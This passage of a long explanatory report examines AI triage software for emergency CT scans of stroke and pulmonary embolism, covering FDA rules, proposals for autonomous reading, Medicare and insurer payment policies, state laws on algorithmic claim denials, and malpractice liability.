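It suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. A manufacturer describes future updates in such a plan and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make those changes without a new application. Harrison.ai replied that this would not help with the evidence the FDA demands for software that looks for many findings. RSNA would make the plans mandatory and let radiologists report problems directly to the FDA.

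While the petition was pending, Harrison.ai obtained a clearance by the ordinary route. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the agency received an application for the company's triage software, Annalise Enterprise, on 28 November 2025 and cleared it on 3 March 2026, after 95 days. That wait was not long, but the company had also spent time and money on testing before it applied.

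### Mitchell Katz and the call to replace radiologists

Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said at a *Crain's New York Business* forum on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that the remarks concerned mammograms and X-rays. Under his proposal, AI would read the images first, and radiologists would check the ones it found abnormal. Katz expected major savings, particularly in breast cancer screening, and asked the other hospital leaders on the panel why they shouldn't push New York to change its rules.

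Changing New York's rules would not be enough for mammograms, because federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret them. None of the reported remarks were about emergency CT.

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same panel that a negative result from its mammography software is wrong about three times in 10,000 for women who aren't at high risk. The rate is low mostly because cancer is rare among women at screening. If 50 of 10,000 women had cancer, a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only 50 times. Software that missed three of the 50 would still be good, with a sensitivity of about 94%.

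Emergency scans don't have this advantage. At Northwell, one in 61 CTPAs that the software didn't flag showed a clot, or about 164 in 10,000. In the worked example of suspected strokes, 13 of 868 unflagged patients had an LVO, or about 150 in 10,000. A negative result on an emergency scan is therefore wrong about 50 times as often as a negative mammogram, going by Lubarsky's figure. An untreated embolism can also kill within days, whereas a woman with a missed breast cancer may have another screening in a year or two.

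Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would "immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), a union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it supported technology that strengthens physicians' judgement but not technology that replaces physicians. Neither response included data on Katz's proposal. Under the proposal, radiologists would still see every image that AI marked abnormal, so any harm would come almost entirely from images it wrongly passed as normal.

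Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, which Katz used to run, questioned how much money AI would save. AuntMinnie reports that radiology labour makes up less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, or less than $92 million. The system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years, so even AI that replaced every radiologist would barely reduce it. The savings could matter more at a hospital that pays high fees for remote night cover, but on these figures the shortage of readers seems a stronger argument for autonomous reading than staff costs.

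### Autonomous reading of chest X-rays

Katz's plan has a close precedent in Europe. In 2022 Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a European certificate for ChestLink, software that issues reports on chest X-rays it finds normal, without a radiologist. If it detects an abnormality or its confidence is low, the X-ray goes to a radiologist. The certificate covers only chest X-rays, not CT.

In a 2023 *Radiology* paper, Plesner and colleagues tested software of this kind on X-rays from about 1,500 patients at Danish hospitals. It identified about 99% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with about 72% for the original radiology reports. But it cleared only about 28% of the normal ones, or roughly 8% of all the X-rays. The test was retrospective, so it did not affect any patient's care.

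That is reassuring about safety, but the workload saving is rather disappointing, since radiologists would still have had to read more than nine X-rays in ten. A looser threshold would clear more normal X-rays but also more abnormal ones. Hospitals with more normal X-rays, such as those that do many routine checks, would save more time.

The X-ray software also checks for more than a stroke or pulmonary embolism program does. It has to determine whether the whole image is normal, so pneumonia, a collapsed lung or a suspicious shadow should each prevent it from closing the case. A CTPA triage program checks only for clots, so a hospital that used one to close scans would lack the whole-image check that makes the European approach fairly safe.

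### Letting software close negative CTPAs

If Katz's approach were applied to emergency CT, software would close the scans it was confident were negative without a radiologist reading them. The best argument for this is that radiologists would have fewer scans to read. At the most sensitive setting in Aidoc's FDA test, a hospital could close about 824 of every 1,000 emergency CTPAs. In the queueing model, closing negative scans did not get flagged patients seen any sooner than interrupting the radiologist did.

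The hospital would first need to know that the software misses almost nothing. In Aidoc's test, the software missed one of 214 clots. To be 95% confident that sensitivity is above 99%, researchers would need to test it on about 300 clots without a miss, because a program with 99% sensitivity would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. One miss would raise the number needed to about 470. If 5% of scans show a clot, finding 300 would take about 6,000 consecutive CTPAs, and experts would also have to reread the scans that seemed normal. A hospital system as large as Northwell could do this.

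The larger problem is that nobody would see the other illnesses on these scans. At the 28% rate cited in *Clot or not?*, about 230 of the 824 patients with closed scans would have had pneumonia or another cause of their breathlessness visible on the scan. Doctors would still treat some of them correctly after recognising the illness from symptoms or another test.

Software that looked for many findings could catch more of these, but it would also close fewer scans. If it correctly flagged all 230 and raised a false alarm on 24% (the rough upper estimate for Aidoc's 11-finding abdominal program) of the remaining 594, it would close about 450 of the original 1,000. That would still save a lot of reading, but it depends on the software detecting every important condition, including those that aren't on its list.

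Closing negative scans without a radiologist makes much less sense for stroke. A patient who can't speak may have a clot in M2 or the basilar artery despite a negative LVO result. Somebody would still have to find out why the patient was ill, and the CTA is one of the best places to look.

### Letting software cover the night

A hospital could instead rely on software only at night and have a radiologist read every scan in the morning. If a scan would otherwise wait until morning, an alert within minutes is better than no alert, especially if about 95% of alerts are right, as at Northwell.

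But the hospital can already get that benefit from ordinary triage software, which alerts a doctor at night. The doctor can then open the scan or call a remote radiologist. Under this design, doctors would also trust the negative results until morning, and might send patients home because of them.

If 7% of scans showed clots and the software made errors at Northwell's rates, then in 1,000 night-time CTPAs it would miss clots in ten or eleven patients, and about five others would get a blood thinner they didn't need. The software might also fail to analyse about 30 of the 1,000 scans, since in Dublin it analysed 97% of CTPAs. In the morning, the radiologist could stop the unnecessary drugs after a dose or so. Patients with missed clots would be safe enough if they were still in the hospital and stable, but the hospital would have to find those who had gone home.

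The main alternative to using software alone is a remote radiologist, which CMS already accepts. Software alone has to be better than that, or so much cheaper or easier to arrange that it justifies the extra missed clots. The case for it is strongest at a hospital that can't find a remote radiologist it can afford. Even there, a safer rule would be to act on positive alerts and keep patients with negative results in the hospital until someone has read their scans.

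An American hospital that left its night scans unread until morning would also have to persuade inspectors that this met the CMS guidance on timely interpretation. That might be possible for a routine knee X-ray, but it would be very hard for a suspected stroke.

### Another physician reading with software

A hospital could also let an emergency doctor or stroke neurologist read the scan with the software's help and send only difficult cases to a radiologist. This would not be autonomous reading. The federal hospital condition already allows it if the medical staff agree, the physician has the right privileges and signs the report, and state law permits it.

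The remote readings by stroke neurologists and the British experiment with emergency clinicians offer some support for this design, but both covered only plain head CTs. The design would help most in small hospitals, where the treating doctor may be the only one awake. The software gives stroke neurologists a second check for a large clot.

The software is least helpful with the findings that physicians most need help to detect. Both are likely to find a clot in M1 but miss one in M2, and both may overlook a lung tumour at the edge of a neck CTA. An emergency doctor reading a CTPA might depend on the software almost entirely, because following small lung arteries takes practice that emergency training doesn't usually provide.

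The qualified-user rule in Harrison.ai's petition is a useful test of who could read these scans without a radiologist. The American College of Radiology wants the rule kept or strengthened for exempted software, and considers it important for this kind of software in general. A stroke neurologist who reads CTAs every week might pass, but an emergency doctor who can't find a small lung clot without the software would fail, and couldn't reliably tell when the software had missed one. For that doctor's patients, a radiologist's reading later the same night would still be the main protection against a missed clot, and the only likely way to find a tumour on the same scan.

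## What insurers pay for and what they automate

An insurer can pay for the triage software and the radiologist's reading, and use its own algorithms to judge whether care was necessary. Some insurers also own the hospital. Most of the published rules are American.

### Medicare's extra payment for stroke alerts

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals a fixed price for most inpatient stays, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group, a category such as stroke treated with thrombectomy. A hospital that buys new software doesn't get a higher price until Medicare recalculates prices from hospitals' past costs, which takes two or three years. In the meantime, Medicare can grant a temporary "new technology add-on payment".

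CMS granted a new technology add-on payment for ContaCT, Viz.ai's LVO program, from 1 October 2020, the start of fiscal year 2021. Murray, Phan and colleagues call it the first insurance reimbursement of an AI system. According to the American College of Radiology's *CMS Releases Inpatient Final Rule* (2020), a hospital received the lesser of 65% of the software's cost and 65% of the amount by which the stay cost more than the DRG payment. The maximum was $1,040, which implies that the software cost $1,600 per patient. If a stay cost $1,000 more than the DRG payment, the hospital got an extra $650. If it cost less, the hospital got nothing extra.

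The payment depended on the hospital using the software, not on whether the alert was right or anyone acted on it. A competitor, Avicenna, announced that its stroke software, CINA LVO, was eligible for the same amount, according to AuntMinnie's *Avicenna wins NTAP award for stroke*.

Viz.ai had to convince CMS that its software substantially improved care. Lobig, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) review the evidence in *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, and think the crucial part was a before-and-after comparison at a large health system. (Lobig works for Bayer, which sells radiology products.) Five days after their strokes, patients treated after the software was introduced had an average severity score of 10.8 on the NIHSS, compared with 21.9 for earlier patients. That is roughly the difference between a moderate and a severe stroke, and faster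 notification can't plausibly explain all of it. The later Houston trial found no significant difference in disability.

ContaCT went on sale in October 2018, so its three years as a new technology ended in October 2021. CMS then extended the payments for 13 technologies by a year. HFMA's *FY 2023 IPPS LTCH Final Rule Summary* (2022) attributes the extension to the pandemic, which had disrupted the data CMS used to set prices. AuntMinnie's *CMS renews reimbursements for Viz.ai stroke AI software* repeats Viz.ai's account, that CMS had ruled that the software saved time and improved outcomes. That doesn't explain why the same extension covered antibiotics and a spinal implant.

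The add-on ended on 30 September 2022. CMS reasoned that the data behind its DRG prices by then included the cost of the software. Medicare still contributes to that cost, but through an average price it also pays to hospitals without the software, so a hospital that cancels its subscription keeps the same DRG payment.

### Lung clots and later add-on payments

CMS refused an add-on payment for Aidoc's pulmonary embolism software in 2021. Lobig and colleagues report that Aidoc had submitted a study in which alerts arrived after 3.9 minutes, compared with 64.1 minutes in the usual workflow. Aidoc also submitted unpublished before-and-after comparisons, in which the average hospital stay fell from 8.8 days to 6.0.

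CMS objected that Aidoc had not compared its software with existing ways of prioritising scans, such as marking them as urgent in the electronic record. Lobig and colleagues think the data did support a substantial improvement, but CMS's objection was a good one. A doctor who strongly suspects an embolism can already ask for an urgent reading, so the software's benefit is whatever it adds to that. The Yale study later found that stays were no shorter.

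CMS also refused RapidAI's program for calculating ASPECTS, a score of undamaged brain regions. RapidAI had shown that the program agreed with experts more closely than radiologists did, but CMS did not accept agreement as proof that patients benefited.

Two later triage programs received smaller add-on payments. AuntMinnie's *CMS approves head NCCT AI product for new technology add-on payments* gives the amount for a program from Annalise.ai that flags obstructive hydrocephalus, a dangerous build-up of fluid in the brain. The *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* (2026) discusses Aidoc's foundation-model program for abdominal CT. The last column in the table is the maximum payment divided by 0.65.

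| Product | First fiscal year | Maximum add-on | Implied cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT, for LVO | 2021 | $1,040.00 | $1,600 |
| Annalise, for hydrocephalus | 2025 | $241.39 | $371 |
| Aidoc CARE, for abdominal findings | 2027 | $137.53 | $212 |

The fall in cost per patient doesn't prove that the software got cheaper, because hospitals usually buy it by subscription and the cost per patient depends on how many patients share the fee. A program that analyses most abdominal scans divides the fee among many patients. CMS has not settled how to calculate the cost per patient for subscriptions.

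The Aidoc payment began on 1 October 2026 and does not cover a program for pulmonary embolism. According to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026), which carries Aidoc's announcement, the payment will last three years and covers only inpatients in traditional Medicare. The program qualified by an easier route for products that the FDA has designated as breakthrough devices, whose makers don't have to show a substantial clinical improvement. CMS has abolished that route for applications from fiscal year 2028. Any new triage program for lung clots will therefore have to show a substantial clinical improvement, a test that Aidoc's lung clot program failed.

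### Billing codes and who did the reading

The add-on does not apply when a patient has a scan in the emergency department and goes home. Hospitals and doctors bill for outpatient tests with procedure codes, most of which the American Medical Association maintains.

A CT scan has two billable parts. The technical part covers the scanner and the staff who run it, and the professional part covers the reading. Medicare pays for the reading only if a physician interprets the scan and the patient's record includes a written report. The fee for reading a CTPA is somewhat under $100. If only software analysed the scan, the hospital could bill for taking it, but nobody could bill for reading it.

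Since 2022 the association's code book has divided medical software by how much of the work it does. Assistive software detects findings and augmentative software measures or analyses them, but a physician still interprets the results. Autonomous software reaches a conclusion without a physician being involved at the time. The best-known code for autonomous software, 92229, covers a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and issues its own report. There appears to be no equivalent code for CT scans of the brain or lungs.

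Triage software is closest to the assistive category, and insurers usually pay no separate fee for it. *A Review of the Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Abdominal Imaging* notes that most AI analysis is not a billable service in the United States, so hospitals have to recover its cost through efficiency or fewer missed findings.

CMS is also reconsidering how it pays for outpatient software that does have its own codes. In July 2026 it proposed an interim policy for "Software as a Medical Service", according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* (2026). The proposal covers 36 codes and would move 21 of them into temporary payment groups at roughly their 2026 rates, which the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) compares to "a structured holding pen".

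It is less clear how private insurers treat triage software for LVO and pulmonary embolism. Many pay a contracted price for an emergency admission, much as Medicare does, so the software is not billed separately and they have little reason to write a policy about it.

### Why insurers pay for plaque analysis

Insurers do write detailed policies for software that measures coronary plaque, the fatty deposits that narrow the heart's arteries. Cigna began covering one such program, from Cleerly, on 1 October 2025 (Pennic, 2025, *Cigna to Cover Cleerly's AI-Based Plaque Analysis, Expanding Access to Cardiovascular Imaging*). The patient must have chest pain, no known coronary artery disease, a heart CT that shows intermediate risk, and no clear sign of a heart attack or similar emergency. UnitedHealthcare and Medicare already covered the analysis, and Cleerly put the number of Americans covered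 at more than 61 million.

Five of the seven contractors that process Medicare claims had proposed similar criteria, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Seeks Input on Local Medicare Contractor Proposal to Cover AI Technology*.

Plaque software gives the doctor a measurement that is hard to get by eye and might otherwise require threading a catheter into the heart, so the insurer knows what it is buying and may save the cost of the invasive test. Triage software alerts the doctor to a clot that a radiologist should report anyway. US device rules forbid it to give any diagnostic information beyond the alert, which keeps the radiologist in place but also leaves the insurer with nothing new to pay for.

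Insurers can also limit plaque analysis to patients whose heart CT gave an uncertain result, but triage software has to run on every scan of the relevant type, before anyone knows which patients are ill.

Medicare has had a bad experience paying for software on every scan. According to Lobig and colleagues, it began paying for computer-aided detection on mammograms in 2002. The share of Medicare mammograms read with this software rose from under 5% in 2001 to 74% in 2008, at an extra cost of $400 million a year. Later studies found the software did not improve diagnosis, and CMS included the fee in the price of the mammogram.

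Lobig and colleagues propose that insurers pay separately for software that improves diagnosis or supplies new information, and generally not for software that only makes the provider more efficient. LVO alerts don't fit clearly into either group, because they save staff time, but a faster thrombectomy mainly benefits the patient and whoever would have paid for years of care. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence aided vessel occlusion detection in acute stroke* found that the software may be cost-effective over patients' lifetimes, but that hospitals are slower to adopt it because the costs and benefits fall to different parties.

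Some practices charge patients directly for AI, with fees of $40 to $100 for AI readings of mammograms (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *AI-enhanced medical imaging*). Direct charges would hardly work for an emergency patient who arrives unable to speak or agree to a fee.

### The reported Medicare denial of February 2026

Radiology Business' *Medicare contractor proposes denying coverage for AI-based brain MRI technology* describes only a proposal, although the publication's newsletter of 27 February 2026 gave it the headline "MAC denies AI coverage". A MAC, or Medicare administrative contractor, is a private company that processes Medicare claims for a group of states and can decide locally what counts as reasonable and necessary.

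National Government Services, the contractor for ten states including New York and Illinois, issued the proposal on 22 January. It concerned software that measures the brain on MRI scans, for example to track Alzheimer's disease over time. The contractor argued that there was insufficient evidence of benefit and that the training data were too uniform. It accepted comments until 8 March, and no final decision appears to be public.

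Another contractor, CGS, had already finalised a similar policy for Kentucky and Ohio, in force from 19 January. According to Discoveries in Health Policy's *Two MACs Block Coverage of AI in Radiology; Should Pathology Be Concerned?* (2026), nobody submitted a comment on it.

Neither policy applies to CT triage for stroke or pulmonary embolism. This kind of denial would make little sense for triage software, because hospitals generally send no separate bill for a contractor to refuse. The New York contractor's reasoning is still relevant to autonomous reading. It noted that results from the software it reviewed are not meant for use "independently of physician interpretation", and it considered that software unproven even as an aid.

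### Algorithms that review claims

Utilization review is an insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary. It can happen before treatment (prior authorization), during a hospital stay or after the hospital submits its claim. The insurer's software analyses records and codes for this check and does not need to process the images.

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large health insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. It found that 37% of these insurers used AI for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for managing the use of care more broadly. The tools extract facts from the patient's record, compare them with the insurer's coverage rules, recommend a decision and draft the decision letter.

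Automating approvals is the easiest part to defend, because software that approved the obvious cases immediately would save everyone time. *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (Stanford Health Policy, 2026) reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023.

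Plans overturned about 82% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, because people appeal only a small fraction of them and presumably choose the stronger cases. Still, the result suggests that many patients with a good case never appeal.

Many plans must have a medical professional review each denial. Mello and colleagues worry that this review can be superficial, because software that assembles the evidence and writes a summary may suggest the answer before the reviewer has opened the file. Radiologists have the same problem with wrong AI results, but they can see the complete scan, whereas an insurance reviewer may see only the summary. Software trained on past decisions can also learn to repeat the insurer's mistakes.

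Mello and colleagues want insurers to use AI only for straightforward approvals, and to have a professional assess harder cases without an AI summary that recommends denial. They concede that this would save less time.

### Challenges to emergency care after the scan

Emergency scans mostly don't need prior authorization because federal law bars insurers from requiring it for emergency care, including the tests needed to find out what is wrong. The law defines an emergency by the "prudent layperson" standard, which requires insurers to cover a visit if a person with average knowledge of health and medicine could reasonably expect serious harm without immediate care. Congress applied this standard to Medicare and Medicaid managed care plans in 1997, and the Affordable Care Act extended it to most private plans in 2010. The No Surprises Act, in force since January 2022, kept it.

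The standard depends on the patient's symptoms on arrival, not the final diagnosis. If 5% of CTPAs for pulmonary embolism are positive, 950 of every 1,000 patients scanned have no clot. Many leave with a diagnosis such as a strained muscle. An insurer that judged visits by final diagnosis could refuse to pay for most of the scans that correctly ruled out a clot.

In 2017 Anthem expanded a policy of refusing to cover emergency visits that it later judged unnecessary. UnitedHealthcare announced a similar policy in June 2021 and postponed it within days, after doctors and hospitals objected. Federal regulators wrote the same year that a health plan may not deny emergency coverage based on the final diagnosis code alone.

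An insurer can also accept that the visit was an emergency and pay less for it. Hospitals bill emergency visits at five levels of complexity, and an insurer may decide that a visit billed as level 5 was really a level 3. UnitedHealthcare has used a program from its sister company, Optum, to calculate the level from the patient's symptoms, the tests performed and any other illnesses. The hospital can dispute the result, but each dispute takes staff time.

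The other common dispute is over whether the patient needed to be admitted. Medicare generally considers an inpatient stay justified if the doctor expects the patient to need hospital care across at least two midnights. Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow this criterion since 2024, though they can still question whether the doctor's expectation was reasonable. Many patients with a low-risk pulmonary embolism can take blood thinners at home, so an insurer may argue that a night in hospital was unnecessary and pay the lower outpatient rate.

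In such a dispute, the hospital relies partly on the radiologist's report, which describes the clot's location and size and whether the right side of the heart is under strain. A triage alert shows only that the software flagged the scan, with a preview labelled as unfit for diagnosis. A hospital that relied on alerts would have weaker evidence that the patient needed to stay, or even had a clot.

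### Laws that require a clinician behind a denial

Several states have passed laws against leaving denials to software. The table lists some of the main ones, along with the federal rule for Medicare Advantage.

| Law | In force since | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules, as revised in 2023 | January 2024 | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise reviews a denial based on medical necessity |
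| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a physician or other qualified professional may deny, delay or change care as unnecessary |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision |
| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or change care |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
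| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director personally reviews the denial, using independent judgement |

Texas has the strictest wording because it bars software from making even part of the decision. The other state laws allow an algorithm to recommend a denial that a clinician then signs, which worries Mello and colleagues.

State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical costs itself, and these plans cover most Americans with job-based insurance. Federal rules require the plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial made on medical grounds, but not when they first deny the claim.

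These laws all regulate coverage decisions, not who must interpret a CT scan. In the United States, hospital rules and state licensing determine that. The laws would apply if an insurer ran its own software on a patient's CTPA, concluded there was no clot and refused to pay for treatment. In California, a qualified professional would have to make that decision.

### Insurers that own hospitals

Kaiser Permanente, the largest American organisation that both insures and treats patients, could in principle decide as an insurer that a radiologist's reading was poor value and stop providing it in its own hospitals. UPMC in Pennsylvania and Intermountain Health in Utah also combine hospitals with insurance plans. None of the three is publicly known to have reduced radiologists' reading of emergency CT scans.

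NYC Health + Hospitals also belongs on this list because it owns an insurer, MetroPlusHealth. The hospital system's chief executive, Mitchell Katz, argued for replacing radiologists, but he spoke as a hospital leader, not as an insurer, and his reported remarks did not cover emergency CT.

An organisation that both insures and treats patients, such as Kaiser, has a better reason than most to make the right decision about skipping radiologist review. It keeps the money it saves on radiologists, but it also pays for the rehabilitation of members whose clots were missed, at least while they remain members. If Kaiser ever stopped having radiologists read the CTPAs that AI marks as negative and published the results, that would be more informative than the same decision by a hospital that could pass the later costs to someone else.

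### Whether any insurer reads emergency scans by AI

No insurer is publicly known to use AI to read emergency CT scans, either to replace the radiologist or to check a claim. The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring, because Mello and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI. They also found that one large insurer had about 1,000 AI tools.

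The idea is plausible because dental insurers already use software to check X-rays that dentists submit with their claims. But hospital claims normally consist of codes, with written records if the insurer asks for them. An insurer that wanted to analyse CT scans would first have to request the images from hospitals, and those requests would leave a record.

Good evidence of the practice would include:

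- a denial letter or court filing that cites software's reading of the images
- a contract or coverage policy that accepts a software result in place of a physician's signed report
- claims data from a hospital that bills for taking emergency CT scans but has no matching bills, or salaried staff, for reading them
- an insurer's application to the FDA, or a purchase of software authorised for autonomous CT reading

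An insurer using AI for prior authorization or paying for a hospital's triage software would not count. Headline writers easily confuse these with reading scans, as the February newsletter shows.

### Who gains when nobody reads the scan

Skipping a reading saves little money directly. In the example of 1,000 suspected strokes, the software left 868 patients unflagged, including 13 with LVOs. A CTA of the head and neck counts as two scans, and Medicare pays less than $200 in total for reading both. Reading the scans of all 868 patients would cost at most about $174,000, or roughly $13,000 per LVO found if the readers caught all 13 and $27,000 if they caught half.

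For pulmonary embolism, at Northwell's error rates and a fee of $100 per scan, having radiologists read the unflagged scans would cost about $9,000 for each missed clot they found. These figures overstate the cost, because the same readings would also find pneumonia, tumours and other illnesses.

Who saves money when a hospital drops the radiologist's reading depends on how the radiologist is paid. If an independent radiology group bills for each scan, the insurer saves the fee and the group loses it, so both have a financial interest in whether radiologists keep reading the scans. If the hospital pays radiologists a salary, or pays a remote service to cover the night, it saves that cost and still receives its fixed payment for the stay. Small hospitals with few scans and expensive night cover therefore have the strongest incentive to drop the reading.

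Some hospitals have the opposite incentive. Medicare pays considerably more for a stroke admission with thrombectomy than for one without, so a thrombectomy centre earns more when someone finds another LVO. The small hospital that first scans the patient usually transfers them to one of these centres, which then receives that revenue.

Private insurers have less reason to worry about long-term disability than their patients do, because people change jobs and insurers, and most move to Medicare at 65. Medicare pays for hospital care and a limited period of rehabilitation, but not for years in a nursing home. Those costs fall on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and on the patient's savings and family.

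## Liability, incident reporting and monitoring after installation

An American patient can sue to try to recover the costs of a missed clot. Suppose the man with chest pain whose CTPA was on the worklist on the ordinary night has a pulmonary embolism that the software doesn't flag. Nobody opens the scan, and the emergency doctor, who sees no alert, sends him home at 4 a.m. A radiologist finds the clot at 8 a.m., but by then the man has collapsed at home. He survives with lasting damage to his heart.

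Most of his claims would be for negligence. He would have to show that somebody who owed him care fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the harm. The standard is what a reasonably competent professional in the same field would have done in similar circumstances, and expert witnesses explain it to the jury. Causation might be his biggest problem. The defendants would argue that a dose at 3 a.m. would not have saved his heart, because blood thinners mainly stop a clot from growing and new ones from forming. The rules vary by state, and some states compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome.

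### The treating doctor and the radiologist

The emergency doctor is in the weakest legal position because they suspected an embolism strongly enough to order the scan, then discharged the patient before anyone had read it. The lack of an alert is a poor excuse. The FDA's form for Aidoc's pulmonary embolism program describes software that flags suspected positive cases, so a doctor who treats the absence of a flag as a negative result is using the software for a purpose the form doesn't describe. A doctor who orders a scan also has a duty to find out the result.

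If the hospital had no radiologist at night, the doctor was the only physician who could have looked at the scan. Courts generally don't expect an emergency doctor to read a CTPA as well as a radiologist, unless the doctor takes on that job by signing the interpretation. The jury would consider whether a reasonable doctor with no reader available would have called a remote service, started a blood thinner on suspicion or kept the man in until morning. A hospital policy of treating unflagged scans as negative would help the doctor's defence and damage the hospital's.

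The claim against the radiologist would be about the delay, because the radiologist never misread the scan. A radiologist who worked steadily through a worklist reordered by the software would have a fair defence. That defence would be weaker if the contract promised a report within an hour, or if the radiologist could see that an emergency CTPA had been waiting since 2 a.m. If the hospital had removed the night radiologist, the man would have no reporting radiologist to sue, though he might sue the radiologist who supervises the CT service for approving the arrangement.

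If a radiologist had read the scan at 2:30 and missed the clot, the jury would have to decide whether the miss was understandable or negligent. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who explains that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it too, and it's difficult to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it.

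### The hospital

A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees. In many states it is also liable for independent contractors, such as a remote radiology group, if patients reasonably take them for hospital staff.

A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. Illinois's highest court accepted this in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* in 1965. Pennsylvania's highest court set out the duties of "corporate negligence" in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* in 1991, which include maintaining adequate equipment, choosing competent physicians, overseeing the care they give and enforcing adequate policies.

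If a radiologist was on duty but had too many scans to read, the man would have to argue that the hospital should have had more staff that night. If the hospital had removed the radiologist, the case would centre on that decision, and he would have strong evidence. The software's labelling assumes that somebody reads every scan, and federal hospital conditions require a practitioner to interpret each one. His lawyer would argue that the FDA's 2022 letter about stroke software should have put the hospital on notice about lung clot software, which is in the same device category. A rural hospital that had tried and failed to find a remote reader would be easier to defend than one that had cut the radiologist's post to save money.

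The FDA generally leaves doctors free to use a cleared device for purposes outside its label, and doing so is not automatically negligent. But a hospital that used triage software to close scans without radiologist review would need its own evidence that this was safe. The manufacturer's test results wouldn't provide that evidence, because the manufacturer tested the software as a tool for ordering the queue.

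### The software company

A patient can sue a manufacturer over a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly includes software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

One missed clot doesn't prove a defect. Aidoc's published sensitivity at its default threshold is 94.4%, so the program should miss about one embolism in eighteen even when it works as described. Many states require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. A lower threshold might qualify, although the company would reply that it causes more false alarms. The claim would be stronger if the software had failed to analyse the scan and had not alerted anyone, since a visible "not analysed" status is an obvious, inexpensive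 alternative.

In a claim over inadequate warnings, the manufacturer would rely on the learned-intermediary rule, under which the maker of a drug or device generally fulfils its duty by warning the physician, who then uses professional judgement on the patient's behalf. Aidoc's labelling contains the necessary warnings, but if the hospital has taken the physician out of the reading, no intermediary can act on them, and the rule makes less sense. The company would then argue that the hospital had misused its product. That defence usually fails if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse, so a company whose sales staff had encouraged hospitals to drop night cover would have great difficulty using it.

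The type of FDA authorisation affects what a patient can sue over. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, partly because that review focuses on equivalence to an older device rather than on safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred most such claims over devices with premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In 2001, the Court also ruled that patients can't sue a company for deceiving the FDA.

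Triage software is a 510(k) product, so the man could sue its manufacturer, which might argue that the special controls for the category override some state-law claims. Software that closed scans by itself might need premarket approval. If it got that approval, a patient whose clot it missed would have no radiologist to sue and only a narrow claim against the manufacturer, leaving the hospital as the main defendant. A De Novo authorisation would probably leave more room for claims, but the law on this is less settled.

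Blame has tended to stay with clinicians. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable because a clinician makes the final decision. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which radiologists were split: 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome with AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

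### The insurer

The man's insurer would probably owe him nothing, because it paid for the scan but had no part in reading it. It could be liable if it had run its own software on the images and refused to cover treatment because of the result, but federal law generally limits members of employers' health plans to recovering the benefit they were denied. An insurer that owns the hospital could be liable as its owner.

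### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' view of a radiologist, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed in a stroke patient or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case. One didn't mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

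| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Contradicting a correct AI alert clearly hurt the radiologist's defence. Agreeing with a wrong negative result may have helped, but the six-point difference from the version without AI could be due to chance in groups of this size. Telling jurors the error rate made them more sympathetic. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this information also made them judge radiologists who had contradicted the AI less harshly.

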